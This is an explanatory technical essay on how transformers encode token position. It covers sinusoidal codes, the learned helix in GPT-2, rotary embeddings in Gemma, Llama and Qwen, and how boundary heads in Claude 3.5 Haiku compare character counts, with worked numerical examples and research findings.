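Without a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones, shuffling the tokens of a prompt would only shuffle attention's outputs. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, therefore added a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. The original position vector was a set of circular codes.

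### One rotation for every position

The vector for position t consists of pairs (cos wt, sin wt), each with its own value of w. A vector with 512 coordinates has 256 pairs. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token and completes a full turn in about 6.3 tokens, while the slowest takes roughly 60,000 tokens.

Moving k tokens along the text turns each pair through the angle wk. *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression* (2021) proves this with the same identity that turned Tuesday into Thursday. The angle depends on k but not on t, so a single matrix, with one rotation for each plane, shifts every position by k. *Attention Is All You Need* chose sines and cosines for this reason, hypothesizing that a model would easily learn to attend by relative position.

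A QK circuit can use the rotation directly. Write p(t) for the pair in one plane. If the QK matrix applies R(wk) there, the position part of the score between tokens i and j is

```
p(i)ᵀ R(wk) p(j) = p(i) · p(j + k) = cos w(i − j − k)
```

The score is highest at j = i − k, so a head with k = 1 attends to the previous token. One plane is not enough to single out the target, for the same reason that the clock algorithm needs several frequencies. In the fastest plane, a token 44 positions away from the target scores 0.9998. In a plane that turns by 0.1 radians per token, that token scores −0.307, but the target's immediate neighbours score 0.995.

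This shows what a head could do with such vectors. When the original paper replaced them with vectors learned in training, translation quality hardly changed (BLEU was 25.7 with the learned vectors and 25.8 without). GPT-2 uses learned vectors, so nothing in its design puts positions on a circle.

### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, one for each position in its longest possible prompt. The small version has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each of its position vectors has 768 coordinates. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) found that three dimensions hold about 90% of the vectors' variance, and that the positions form a helix in those dimensions. All but the largest of the nine GPT-2 models he plotted had a clear helix. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows the same shape in a much smaller network with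 no MLPs.

The helix is nearly perpendicular to the token embeddings. Gibson (2025) reports in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* that the cosine similarity between a token embedding and a position vector never exceeds 0.15. A head can therefore read position in one subspace and token identity in another, even though the model has added the two vectors.

The curve is also very smooth. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged GPT-2's activations at each position over 6,400 texts and found a spiral in the later layers too. Low-frequency waves accounted for more than 99% of the pattern of similarities between positions. A smooth curve makes it easy to tell the start of a text from the middle but hard to tell adjacent positions apart, though some heads in GPT-2 do so.

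### Averaging neighbouring positions

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. By a loose criterion, GPT-2 Small has 69 such heads out of 144. The clearest is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero), which gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. A natural hypothesis is that such a head uses the rotation formula to get from the current token's point on the helix to the previous token's point.

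In an August 2023 follow-up, Yedidia tested this by averaging the position vectors in groups of 5, 10 or 20, so that all positions in a group shared one vector. A head that relied on these vectors to find the previous token would be unable to tell it from the others in its group. But GPT-2's output barely changed, and performance began to break down only with groups of 50 or 100. On a prompt that asked for a string to be repeated, the model still distinguished "apple" from "orange" with over 99% confidence, even though the answer depended on the order of neighbouring words. The main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, were unaffected.

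The causal mask supplies the missing information. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/10 at the tenth position and 1/11 at the eleventh, so its output depends on position even if the position vectors do not vary. Yedidia proposed that early heads of this kind write a new position signal into the residual stream. To isolate this signal, he ran prompts that repeat a single word 1,024 times and subtracted the average activation. By layer 2, the result was another helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original (within 10 degrees) but following a visibly different path.

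Averaging this second helix in groups of ten, just before the heads read it, badly damaged L2H2 but barely affected L4H11. So L2H2 reads a helix, but not the one in the embedding matrix. L4H11 seems to combine the outputs of at least six earlier, less precise previous-token heads. When Yedidia stopped every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, L4H11's pattern broke down. That experiment disabled both the evenly spread heads and the early previous-token heads, so it shows that L4H11 depends on earlier attention but doesn't show which kind. The even weights also change very slowly late in a text (by 0.000004 between positions 500 and 501), and Yedidia inferred this part of the mechanism without tracing it head by head.

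*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five heads in layers 1 and 2 whose output varies with position but not with the word. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) reports that swapping the position vectors of the words in an acronym barely changed the attention of the heads that pick out the letters, but swapping how strongly earlier heads attended to the first token affected performance.

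In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied why deep layers give 56% of their attention to the first token. After the first layer, they swapped the position signals of the first two tokens. Swapping the original position vectors left 99% of this attention in place, while swapping the versions transformed by the first MLP left only 6%. The deep heads therefore read the MLP's transformed version of the position vector.

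### Reading the helix along its tangent

In Yedidia's account, the query in the early head L2H2 points along the tangent of the helix, the direction in which the curve is heading at the current position, rather than at the previous position. Later tokens therefore score higher than earlier ones. The causal mask removes the future tokens, which would leave the current token with the highest score, but L2H2 also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, so the previous token scores highest.

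The advantage is a larger margin. Suppose that positions lie on a circle, one degree apart:

| Token | Query points at previous position | Query points along tangent | Tangent, with matching token lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three back | 0.9994 | −0.052 | −0.052 |
| Two back | 0.9998 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| Previous | 1 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Current | 0.9998 | 0 | −0.100 |

With the first method, the previous token leads by 0.00015, and a little noise from the rest of the residual stream would erase that lead. With the second, it leads by 0.0175, over a hundred times as much.

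In the circle's plane, the tangent is the position vector rotated by 90 degrees, so the QK circuit still applies a fixed rotation. The score becomes sin w(j − i) instead of cos w(i − j − 1). On a closed circle this would fail at long range, because a token 270 positions back would get the maximum score of 1. A helix also advances along its axis, and a query with a component in that direction can lower the scores of distant tokens.

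The tangent account, unlike the neighbour hypothesis, predicts that if a word occurs twice in a row, the penalty for matching tokens will also apply to the previous token, and the head will miss it. Yedidia saw this failure in the attention patterns, and all six early heads he examined had lower scores for the current token.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found a related ramp in GPT-2's first layer using only the weights. GPT-2 adds a constant bias to each query, and the product of that bias with the position vectors projects the helix onto a line, giving a value that rises steadily with position. The product of two position vectors adds a wave that also favours nearby tokens, but softmax almost entirely suppresses its more distant peaks. For head L0H7 at position 500, the attention predicted from these two terms resembled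 the attention on real text.

L0H7 is also one of the exceptions to Yedidia's averaging result. Attention plots made at a commenter's request showed that averaging the original vectors mattered for L0H4 and L0H7. *Positional kernels of attention heads* lists both among the three first-layer heads that attend locally. No attention layer comes before these heads, so any precise position signal they use must come from the embedding matrix.

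The neighbour hypothesis holds in at least one other network. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines the small two-layer model without MLPs, whose previous-token head is in the first layer. Given only position vectors, this head scored the previous position highest, followed by the current position and the one two back, which scored about the same. The scores form a peak, as the rotation formula predicts, rather than a ramp. A second head gave 59% of its attention to the position two tokens back. Both results are for a query at position 8, near the start of the text, where neighbouring vectors may be easier to tell apart.

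Two models with the same kind of helix can find the previous token in different ways. We can't tell from Song and Zhong's data which way is more common in GPT-2. In more than 43% of its heads, the position part of the attention score was usually highest at the current token. Because later tokens are masked, this could result from either a ramp that rises toward later positions or a peak at the current position.

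### What layer normalisation does to the sum

A head reads the helix only after layer normalisation has divided the sum of the token vector e and the position vector p by a measure of its size. Position can therefore alter how strongly a word comes through, and the word can alter how strongly its position does. Because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, Gibson approximates the length of the sum by Pythagoras:

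```
|e + p| ≈ √( |e|² + |p|² )
```

If a token vector of length 4 is added to a perpendicular position vector of length 3, the sum has length 5, and dividing by that length leaves the token part with length 0.8. If the position vector had length 7.5 instead, the sum would have length 8.5, and the token part would shrink to 0.47. A neuron or head with fixed weights would then respond differently to the same word depending on its position in the text.

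GPT-2 largely avoids this. Gibson found that the lengths of its position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 or so. If |p| is constant, the divisor depends only on the word, and an attention head can use the same weights for that word throughout the text. Gibson's suggestion that training favours constant lengths for this reason is plausible but untested.

Even when position vectors have constant length, a longer token vector shrinks the helix, and Kamoda and colleagues found that rare tokens have larger embeddings. The shrinking does not change angles, so for a query it mostly changes how sharp attention is, but not which position scores highest.

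The first position is a useful exception. Its vector is much larger than the others, so its position score is divided by a larger number. The score is negative before the division, so the larger divisor brings it closer to zero. For example, −10 becomes −5 when divided by 2 but −1 when divided by 10. Kamoda and colleagues describe this as an "if-then" condition that raises attention to the first token.

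Normalisation may also explain why GPT-2 learned a helix. Yedidia remarked that a human engineer might have stored position as a number along a line. A reader objected in the comments on his post that normalisation could remove that number, because it maps all points on a ray from the origin to the same point on the sphere. A circle would survive normalisation, but a long text would need the circle stretched into another dimension to keep its positions distinct. Another commenter replied that a line is just a helix without curvature, so a straight line would be the coincidence that needs explaining. Nobody in the thread tested either idea.

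### Sorting heads by symmetry

If a head attends only by relative position, its pattern looks the same when one shifts both tokens by the same amount. Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, turns this into a score based on group theory. He averages a head's attention over several texts into a matrix R, symmetrises it, and compares the result of applying a shift π before and after R:

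```
residual = average over shifts π of  ‖πR − Rπ‖ / (‖π‖ ‖R‖)
```

Thornton then divides by the residual of a random matrix. A score of 0 means that only the distance between tokens matters. GPT-2's table of dot products between position vectors scored 0.056, so it nearly has the symmetry that a fixed rotation needs. Of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, 7 scored below 0.5, 124 scored above 0.9, and 13 fell in between. Thornton calls the low-scoring group positional heads and the high-scoring group content heads.

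Thornton replaced the seven positional heads' attention with fixed patterns that contain one weight for each distance. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.5%, and nearly all of that came from L0H4, which is close to the threshold. Giving seven content heads uniform attention raised perplexity by 89%, but giving them their own average attention did not raise it. Fixed patterns can therefore replace the attention of both kinds of head, but only the positional heads' patterns reduce to a short list of distances.

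The averaging also hides some dependence on content. The positional class includes L0H1, but Kamoda and colleagues found that this head scores identical tokens highest. Every token is identical to itself, so when averaged over many texts, such a head can look as if it attends to the current position based on position alone. The class ranges from three to seven heads depending on the texts used, but always includes L0H1.

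L4H11 and L0H4 also belong to this class. In Yedidia's experiments, blurring the original position vectors changed L0H4 but barely affected L4H11, so heads that produce similarly regular patterns can get their position information from different places.

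## Rotary position embeddings: rotation built into the attention head

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021), builds rotation into the attention head. Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 all use it. GPT-2 instead had to learn both its position vectors and the weights that read them, and its heads don't always use the rotation that a helix makes possible.

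### From positions to distances

A head computes a query q = W_Q x_m for the token at position m and a key k = W_K x_n for the token at position n. Without RoPE, its score is their dot product. RoPE adds a step before the dot product. It splits the d coordinates of each query and key into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates pair j by the token's position times a fixed angle θ_j:

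```
q_j → R(mθ_j) q_j
k_j → R(nθ_j) k_j
θ_j = 10000^(−2(j−1)/d)
```

In papers on RoPE, θ_j is called the pair's frequency, although it is an angle per token, like w in the earlier sections. The angles range from one radian per token for the first pair to about 1/10,000 of a radian for the last, as in the original transformer's position vectors.

Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and two rotations in the same plane add their angles. For a single pair, the dot product is therefore

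```
(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = qᵀ R(mθ)ᵀ R(nθ) k
                      = qᵀ R((n−m)θ) k
```

Only the difference between the two positions remains. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) writes the same result with complex numbers. Rotating by mθ then means multiplying by e^(imθ), and the two exponentials combine into e^(i(m−n)θ).

Write D = m − n for how many tokens back the key is, and α for the angle by which k is ahead of q before the rotation. The pair then contributes

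```
|q| |k| cos(θD − α)
```

and the head adds up the contributions of all its pairs. The tokens' vectors determine the lengths |q| and |k| and the angle α, while position enters only through θD.

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, where every later component can read it. RoPE adds nothing to the stream and instead rotates the queries and keys, which the model discards after comparing them. It doesn't rotate the value vectors, so a head copies a token's content without a position label. Because the rotation is part of the attention operation rather than a stored representation, a search for a position circle in the stream would not find it. Information about position can still reach the stream indirectly, since the attention weights depend on position and the causal mask still applies.

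### Tuning a head to the previous token

Suppose that a head should attend to the previous token. Its weights can give every query and key length 1 in some pair and put the key ahead of the query by α = θ. The pair then contributes cos θ(D − 1), which is highest at D = 1. The table shows a pair with θ = 1, a pair with θ = 0.1, and their sum:

| Tokens back (D) | θ = 1 | θ = 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
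| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

The fast pair separates the previous token from its neighbours but gives nearly the same score to the token seven back, because the two are six radians apart, which is almost a full turn. The slow pair separates these two tokens. At 64 tokens back, both pairs have nearly returned to their angles for the previous token, and a third pair with θ = 0.01 is needed to lower the total there to 2.79 out of 3. The clock algorithm adds up several frequencies for the same reason.

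Longer queries and keys make attention more selective, because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights. If both vectors have length 5 in each pair, scores grow 25-fold (ignoring the constant that heads divide scores by). The previous token then gets 2.7 times as much attention as the token seven back with the fast pair alone, and over 200 times as much with the first two pairs.

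The angle α can also be tuned to any other distance. This weakens one of the original arguments for RoPE, that it makes attention decay as tokens get further apart. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues point out in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2024) that the argument assumes queries and keys that already point in the same direction. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also show how to choose a key for any given query so that the score is highest at any chosen distance.

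### Fast and slow pairs in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues then looked at how a trained model, Gemma 7B, uses the pairs. It has 16 heads per layer and 128 pairs per head. The product |q||k| limits how much a pair can contribute to the score, so they measured the average length of the queries and keys in each pair on ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs had by far the longest vectors in nearly every layer. Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic gave similar patterns, but the value vectors, which are not rotated, did not show this pattern.

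The exceptions were mainly in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer, a previous-token head and a "diagonal" head in which each token attends to itself, stood out for their use of fast pairs. The researchers could identify such heads quite reliably by their use of the fastest pairs. They do not know why a model would learn a diagonal head, which does little more than copy what the residual stream already carries, and suggest that it may be a training "bug".

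To check whether these heads follow the construction in the table, they compared each score with the value it would have if the rotated query and key were perfectly aligned. In the first-layer diagonal head, a token's score for itself was roughly 70% to 80% of this maximum. In the previous-token head, the score for the preceding token was only 18% to 45% of the maximum. This is still substantial alignment, since two random vectors with 256 coordinates would score close to zero, but the construction describes the diagonal head much better.

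A head without position encoding cannot produce either pattern on its own. The proof uses a start-of-text marker followed by the same token twice. The two copies have identical keys, so the last token must give them equal attention, and neither can get more than half. This applies to a head that receives token embeddings with no position information, as in the first layer. Deeper heads may receive position information that earlier layers extracted from the causal mask, as several heads in GPT-2 do.

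Barbero and colleagues propose that the slow pairs carry content, because their rotation hardly changes a comparison between two tokens. Their most detailed example is a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. Fast pairs detect that the apostrophe is exactly one token back. Pair 119, which turns by 0.0002 radians per token, handles the default. Its vectors before rotation are roughly as follows:

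| Vector | Value in pair 119 | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query of an ordinary token | (−4.1, 11.3) | |
| Key of an ordinary token | (11.2, −3.5) | −85.5 |
| Key of the start marker | (−2.5, 1.3) | +24.9 |

Over Gemma's full context of about 8,000 tokens, this pair makes only a quarter turn. Applying the rotation at that distance to the vectors in the table gives about +21 for the start marker and −106 for an ordinary token, so the head can still distinguish them. By the same calculation, the marker's contribution reaches zero at about 11,300 tokens and then becomes negative. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that a head with one rotating pair cannot keep attending to a chosen token at every distance if the text is long enough.

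### Slash patterns

A head that always attends to the token a fixed number of positions back produces a diagonal line in a plot of its attention weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this line a slash in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. Using 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, they searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for heads that gave, on average, at least 10% of their attention to the token at one fixed distance. Evenly spread attention would give any one distance well under 1%. All three models had such heads for distances below five.

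The slashes also appeared on prompts made of random tokens, where most of these heads kept more than half of their original score. The formula for a pair's contribution suggests how this is possible. If |q|, |k| and α are the same for every token, the score depends only on D:

```
score(D) = Σ_j A_j cos(θ_j D − α_j)
```

Cheng and colleagues found that the slash heads come close to this condition. In each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the squared size of either the queries or the keys, averaged over the slash heads. The residual-stream vectors and weight matrices were much more varied, so the uniformity arises when the weights are applied to the stream. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone around a common axis, and the heads read mostly the component along that axis. The researchers attribute the uniformity in Qwen to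 a large constant vector that the model adds to its queries and keys.

They tested the role of the rotations by leaving six of the 64 pairs unrotated. The slash weakened most when the six came from the fastest-rotating third of the pairs, less when they came from the middle third, and least when they came from the slowest. Together with Barbero and colleagues' measurements, this is good evidence that short-range positional heads depend on fast rotations.

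The paper also reports slashes at distances of 804, 937 and 1,934 tokens in Qwen. The threshold for these was only 0.1% of attention, two to five times what evenly spread attention would give. These heads measurably favor one distance, but they don't concentrate their attention on a single token as the short-range heads do.

A theorem in the same paper shows that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head in a two-layer model. It assumes that all embeddings share a common component and that the cosines of the fast pairs add up to a sharp spike at a single distance. Because the theorem assumes this spike, training only has to move it to the previous token. The theorem therefore explains how a model finds the pattern more than why the frequencies permit it.

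### Removing the directional part of the rotation

To look one token back, a head has to treat "one back" differently from "one ahead". Expanding the cosine shows which part of the score does this:

```
|q||k| cos(θD − α) = a cos θD + b sin θD
a = |q||k| cos α,   b = |q||k| sin α
```

The cosine term is the same for D and −D, but the sine term changes sign. In the worked example, deleting the sine terms lowers the previous token's total from 2.00 to 1.28 and leaves the current token's at 1.54, so the head would attend to the wrong token.

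Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, made this deletion in every head of two Pythia models and Llama 3 8B, one head at a time, and measured the effect on induction. Induction is the ability to continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, and it relies on a previous-token head. In each model, the most damaging deletion was in one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores. It raised the induction loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B, and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama. The deletion had little effect in most other heads, including other strong previous-token heads.

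Li also scored how much the weights W_QᵀW_K act as a rotation in seven models. In the three RoPE models, the five strongest previous-token heads ranked high among their model's heads (median percentiles of 79 to 89). They ranked low in three models with learned position vectors, including GPT-2, and in one that subtracts a distance penalty from the attention scores (14 to 26). The low ranking in GPT-2 fits the evidence that its clearest previous-token head does not rotate the original helix.

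Trained heads use the sine terms, but a network can work without them. Li trained small two-layer models while penalising these terms until they disappeared. The models took about 1.4 times as long to learn induction, then performed as well as models trained without the penalty. Their previous-token heads used only cosines, which give the previous and next tokens the same score, but the causal mask removed the next token.

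### Positional and symbolic heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, precisely define the two roles that Barbero and colleagues described. A head is positional if shuffling the earlier tokens in a prompt leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolic if each token keeps its score wherever it moves.

A head that attends selectively cannot be both positional and symbolic. When two tokens swap places, the attention scores at their positions stay the same in a positional head and swap with the tokens in a symbolic head. A head can do both only if the two scores are equal, and since this holds for every swap, all the scores must be equal. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which a head's deviations from purely positional and purely symbolic behavior together bound how much its scores can vary.

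The team measured both tendencies in Gemma 2 2B with prompts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours. They swapped sentences and checked whether attention stayed at the same position or followed the moved sentence. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. When they analysed each pair of coordinates separately, slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which implies nearly even attention. The method may partly explain this result, because it averages attention over blocks of text. A sentence such as "Alice likes the color Red" is about as long as one turn of the fastest pair, so averaging over it would hide the wave that the rotation produces in attention.

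The researchers then controlled the frequency directly by training a one-layer model whose single head had one pair and one fixed θ. In the positional task, the prompt ended with a number, and the model had to output the symbol at that position. In the symbolic task, it had to find the earlier entry that matched the last symbol. The model failed the positional task when θ was too small and the symbolic task when θ was too large. A third task, finding the most recent of several matching entries, requires both abilities. The model could not solve it with one pair but could with two, one left unrotated to match the symbol and the other turning slowly enough to favour recent entries.

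When θ was too small, the model did worst on targets in the middle of the prompt. A small θ gives nearby positions almost the same score as the target, and a target in the middle has close neighbours on both sides, while one at the end has them on only one side.

For the positional task, θ must also be at most 2π/n to distinguish n positions. Otherwise the pair completes a full turn within the prompt, and two positions can get the same score. For 4,096 positions, the limit is 0.0015 radians per token, which falls within the slowest third of the standard pairs. A slow pair can therefore be used for purely positional attention if the range of positions is wide enough.

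### The dispute over low frequencies

In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) argue that the training data determine which rotary pairs a model uses. A low-frequency pair's contribution still changes with distance, only more gradually, so they regard it as encoding position coarsely. They therefore reject the idea that low frequencies encode meaning and high ones encode position.

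If a pair of dimensions rotates by θ per token, one measure of how well it separates a token at distance D from one at distance zero is 1 − cos θD. This grows until θD reaches half a turn and then falls, so the pair orders distances correctly only up to π/θ, which is called its field. Suppose the relevant information lies within 100 tokens. A pair with θ = 1 has a field of only three tokens. A pair with θ = 0.001 has a field of over 3,000, but it separates distances 0 and 100 by just 0.005. A pair with θ = π/100 has a field of exactly 100 tokens and separates distances 0 and 100 by 2, the maximum.

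In general, if the relevant distances extend up to W, the best frequency is π/W. This follows almost directly from requiring a single pair to cover the whole range. A head with many pairs doesn't have to meet that requirement, so support for the rule has to come from experiments.

In the main experiment, a two-layer model read sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers whose underlying value was constant within each block. The model always had to output the number 16 places back, and only the block length B changed, from 32 to 2,048. The second layer used lower frequencies when blocks were longer, and their average followed 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. In a second experiment, 12-layer models trained on school mathematics problems with 2, 5 or 10 steps also used lower frequencies for longer problems.

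These results are strong evidence that the data affect which frequencies a model uses. Qwen2.5-1.5B also used frequencies nearly evenly before training and mainly used slow pairs afterwards. Its pattern of use was almost the same for general instructions and mathematics problems.

In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a task of detecting whether a marked token lies inside a given window. Wider windows led to lower frequencies. For a window 32 tokens wide and centred 512 tokens away, their one-head model relied mainly on its second pair. With the standard formula, this pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, so each positive half-wave is 31 tokens long, about the width of the window. Wu and colleagues' rule, applied to the farthest relevant distance of 528 tokens, would predict a much lower frequency of about 0.006. The width of the target region seems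 to matter more here than its distance.

None of these experiments shows that slow pairs in language models carry no content. In the apostrophe head, pair 119 gives −85 or +25 depending on which token it compares, and the rotation makes little difference within the context Gemma uses. The two sides partly describe different factors in the same product. The coefficients a and b depend on the tokens, while cos θD and sin θD depend on the distance. The two sides still disagree about whether the model needs the slow change with distance.

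Barbero and colleagues' training experiments bear on this. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with an 8,192-token context and left some of the pairs unrotated, so that those pairs could compare only content. The table gives the models' perplexity (lower is better):

| Pairs left unrotated | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
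| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

They take the second row as support for their view because the model did slightly better without the slowest rotations. But the improvement is very small, and on Wikipedia the model also improved slightly without the fastest ones. It is safer to conclude that removing the slowest rotations did no harm. These pairs have fields from about 3,100 to 31,000 tokens, so the model did not need them to read position coarsely at this context length.

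The result in the fourth row supports Wu and colleagues. That variant leaves the middle half of the pairs unrotated, with fields from about 31 to 3,100 tokens, and perplexity rises on both datasets. Models seem to benefit from coarse position at those scales. The boundary between the two uses probably depends on context length, since a pair with a θ of 0.0001 makes about an eighth of a turn in 8,000 tokens but just over two full turns in 128,000.

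### Stretching a trained rotation

Position interpolation, a common way to run a model on longer texts than it saw in training, divides every θ_j by the same factor. The weights, and therefore the angles α, stay as they were. Halving both frequencies in the worked example gives

```
cos(D/2 − 1) + cos(D/20 − 0.1)
```

which now peaks at D = 2. The previous-token head has become a head that looks two tokens back.

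Wu and colleagues demonstrated this shift with a model trained on eight pairs of items, where the answer was always near the middle. With sixteen pairs, the unmodified model still attended the same number of tokens back, but halving the frequencies moved its attention towards the new middle. Interpolation therefore helps when the relevant distances grow with the text and hurts when they stay fixed. In Llama 2 7B, which has a 4,096-token context, interpolation preserved some ability to solve lists of short arithmetic problems in longer prompts, but accuracy fell at all lengths. At 16,000 tokens, the model's perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among ten digits would give.

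Attention heads need different rotation frequencies because some attend at a fixed distance and others attend across the whole text. In Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues found a head in the first layer that spread its attention over a few hundred tokens, and over more as the text grew. Another head, in layer 29, concentrated on one or two tokens regardless of the text's length. They therefore trained models in which each head learned its own frequencies, and deeper layers generally learned lower ones.

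## Attention heads that rotate one learned curve onto another

RoPE encodes distance in tokens, but some tasks depend on distance in other units. Lines in emails, source code and scanned books often have a maximum length in characters, and a model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is full. It receives only tokens, which vary in length, so it must count characters, infer the line width and compare the two.

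Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, does this. They removed the line breaks from passages of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more characters, including the space before it, so Haiku predicts a line break. In a version about element 50, the next word is "tin", which needs four and fits.

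### Two counts on two curves

The team averaged Haiku's activations after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. The first six components contained 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form a curve that is roughly a helix, and in the other three the curve twists further.

A simplified version of such a curve combines three circular codes, which make one, two and three turns over 150 characters:

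```
c(i) = (cos wi, sin wi, cos 2wi, sin 2wi, cos 3wi, sin 3wi) / √3
w = 2.4° per character
```

Every c(i) has length 1. Neighbouring counts are 0.090 apart, compared with 0.042 on a single circle of the same radius, so the extra bends make adjacent counts easier to tell apart. The bends also cause some interference. The dot product of two counts falls from 1 to 0.63 when they are 10 characters apart and to −0.44 at 30, then rises to 0 at 50. Haiku's vectors have the same pattern of falling and rising similarity, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that it appears whenever many points that should resemble only their neighbours are packed into a few dimensions.

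Haiku's real curve is close to this kind. Waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for their number. The main difference is that Haiku represents large counts less precisely than small ones. The count is also noisy, and classifiers trained to read it from the activations had a typical error of five characters.

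In Haiku, each newline token stores the line width, which is the number of characters between it and the previous newline. These widths lie on a similar curve. An attention head can therefore compare the current token's count with the width stored at an earlier newline.

### Sliding one curve along the other

A head that detects the approaching end of a line, which Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, forms its query from the current count i and its key from the width k. Write ℓ(k) for the vector that represents the width. The relevant part of the score is

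```
score(i, k) = c(i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K ℓ(k)
```

If the QK matrix maps ℓ(k) to c(k − ε), where ε is a fixed offset, the score is the similarity between the counts i and k − ε. It is highest when i = k − ε, which is when ε characters remain. The same weights work for every width. With an offset of 5, the head attends most strongly to the newline at count 45 when the width is 50 and at count 95 when the width is 100.

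Sliding five characters along the simplified curve means rotating by 12, 24 and 36 degrees in its three planes. Fixed rotations also shift the position vectors originally used in transformers. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most sharply bent curves have no linear map that slides them along themselves. The learned curve's resemblance to a set of waves therefore matters for the computation. RoPE also rotates queries and keys, but by angles determined by token positions, whereas a boundary head's rotation is in its learned weights and acts on counts that earlier layers computed.

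Gurnee and colleagues tested this account on the weights. They trained one classifier direction for each count and one for each width, then passed the count directions through W_Q and the width directions through W_K. Before these projections, the best-matching directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.25, and each count best matched the equal width. Afterward, the similarity was close to 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. "Rotation" is a slight simplification, because the head also projects both curves into its own smaller subspace.

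### Why a straight line would not be enough

If the model instead stored the count i and the width k as single numbers, each along one direction, a head could scale and shift each number before multiplying them, which gives (ai + b)(ck + d). For any given width, this score is linear in i, so it can rise or fall as the line fills but cannot peak a few characters before the end. A fixed threshold would also correspond to different distances from the end of the line at different widths. With the plain product i × k, a score of 2,250 corresponds to count 45 when the width is 50, but to a count between 22 and 23 when the width is 100.

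This argument by Gurnee and colleagues needs a qualification, because a head may also be able to read a constant from the residual stream. It could then compute i − k from the pairs (i, 1) and (k, 1). That difference reaches −5 at the same distance from the end of every line, so it could serve as a warning that the line is about to end. But it rises steadily, and no single head could use it to pick out a particular distance.

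Representing counts along a straight line also makes it hard to keep 150 of them distinct. If neighbouring counts are far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalisation removes differences in length, and the directions of vectors along a straight line span at most half a turn. On a rippling curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths while their directions keep changing.

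### Several heads with different offsets

A peak has the same height at equal distances on either side, so one boundary head leaves an ambiguity. The simplified curve shows this with two heads, whose offsets are chosen only for illustration:

| Characters left | Score with offset 11 | Score with offset 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 17 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The first head gives the same score at distances of 5 and 17 characters, but the second gives them different scores. In Haiku, one of the boundary heads produces similar outputs at these two distances. The same layer has other heads with different offsets, usually making a set of about three. Several layers contain such sets. Some heads shift the count curve towards larger widths, some towards smaller ones, and some keep equal counts aligned.

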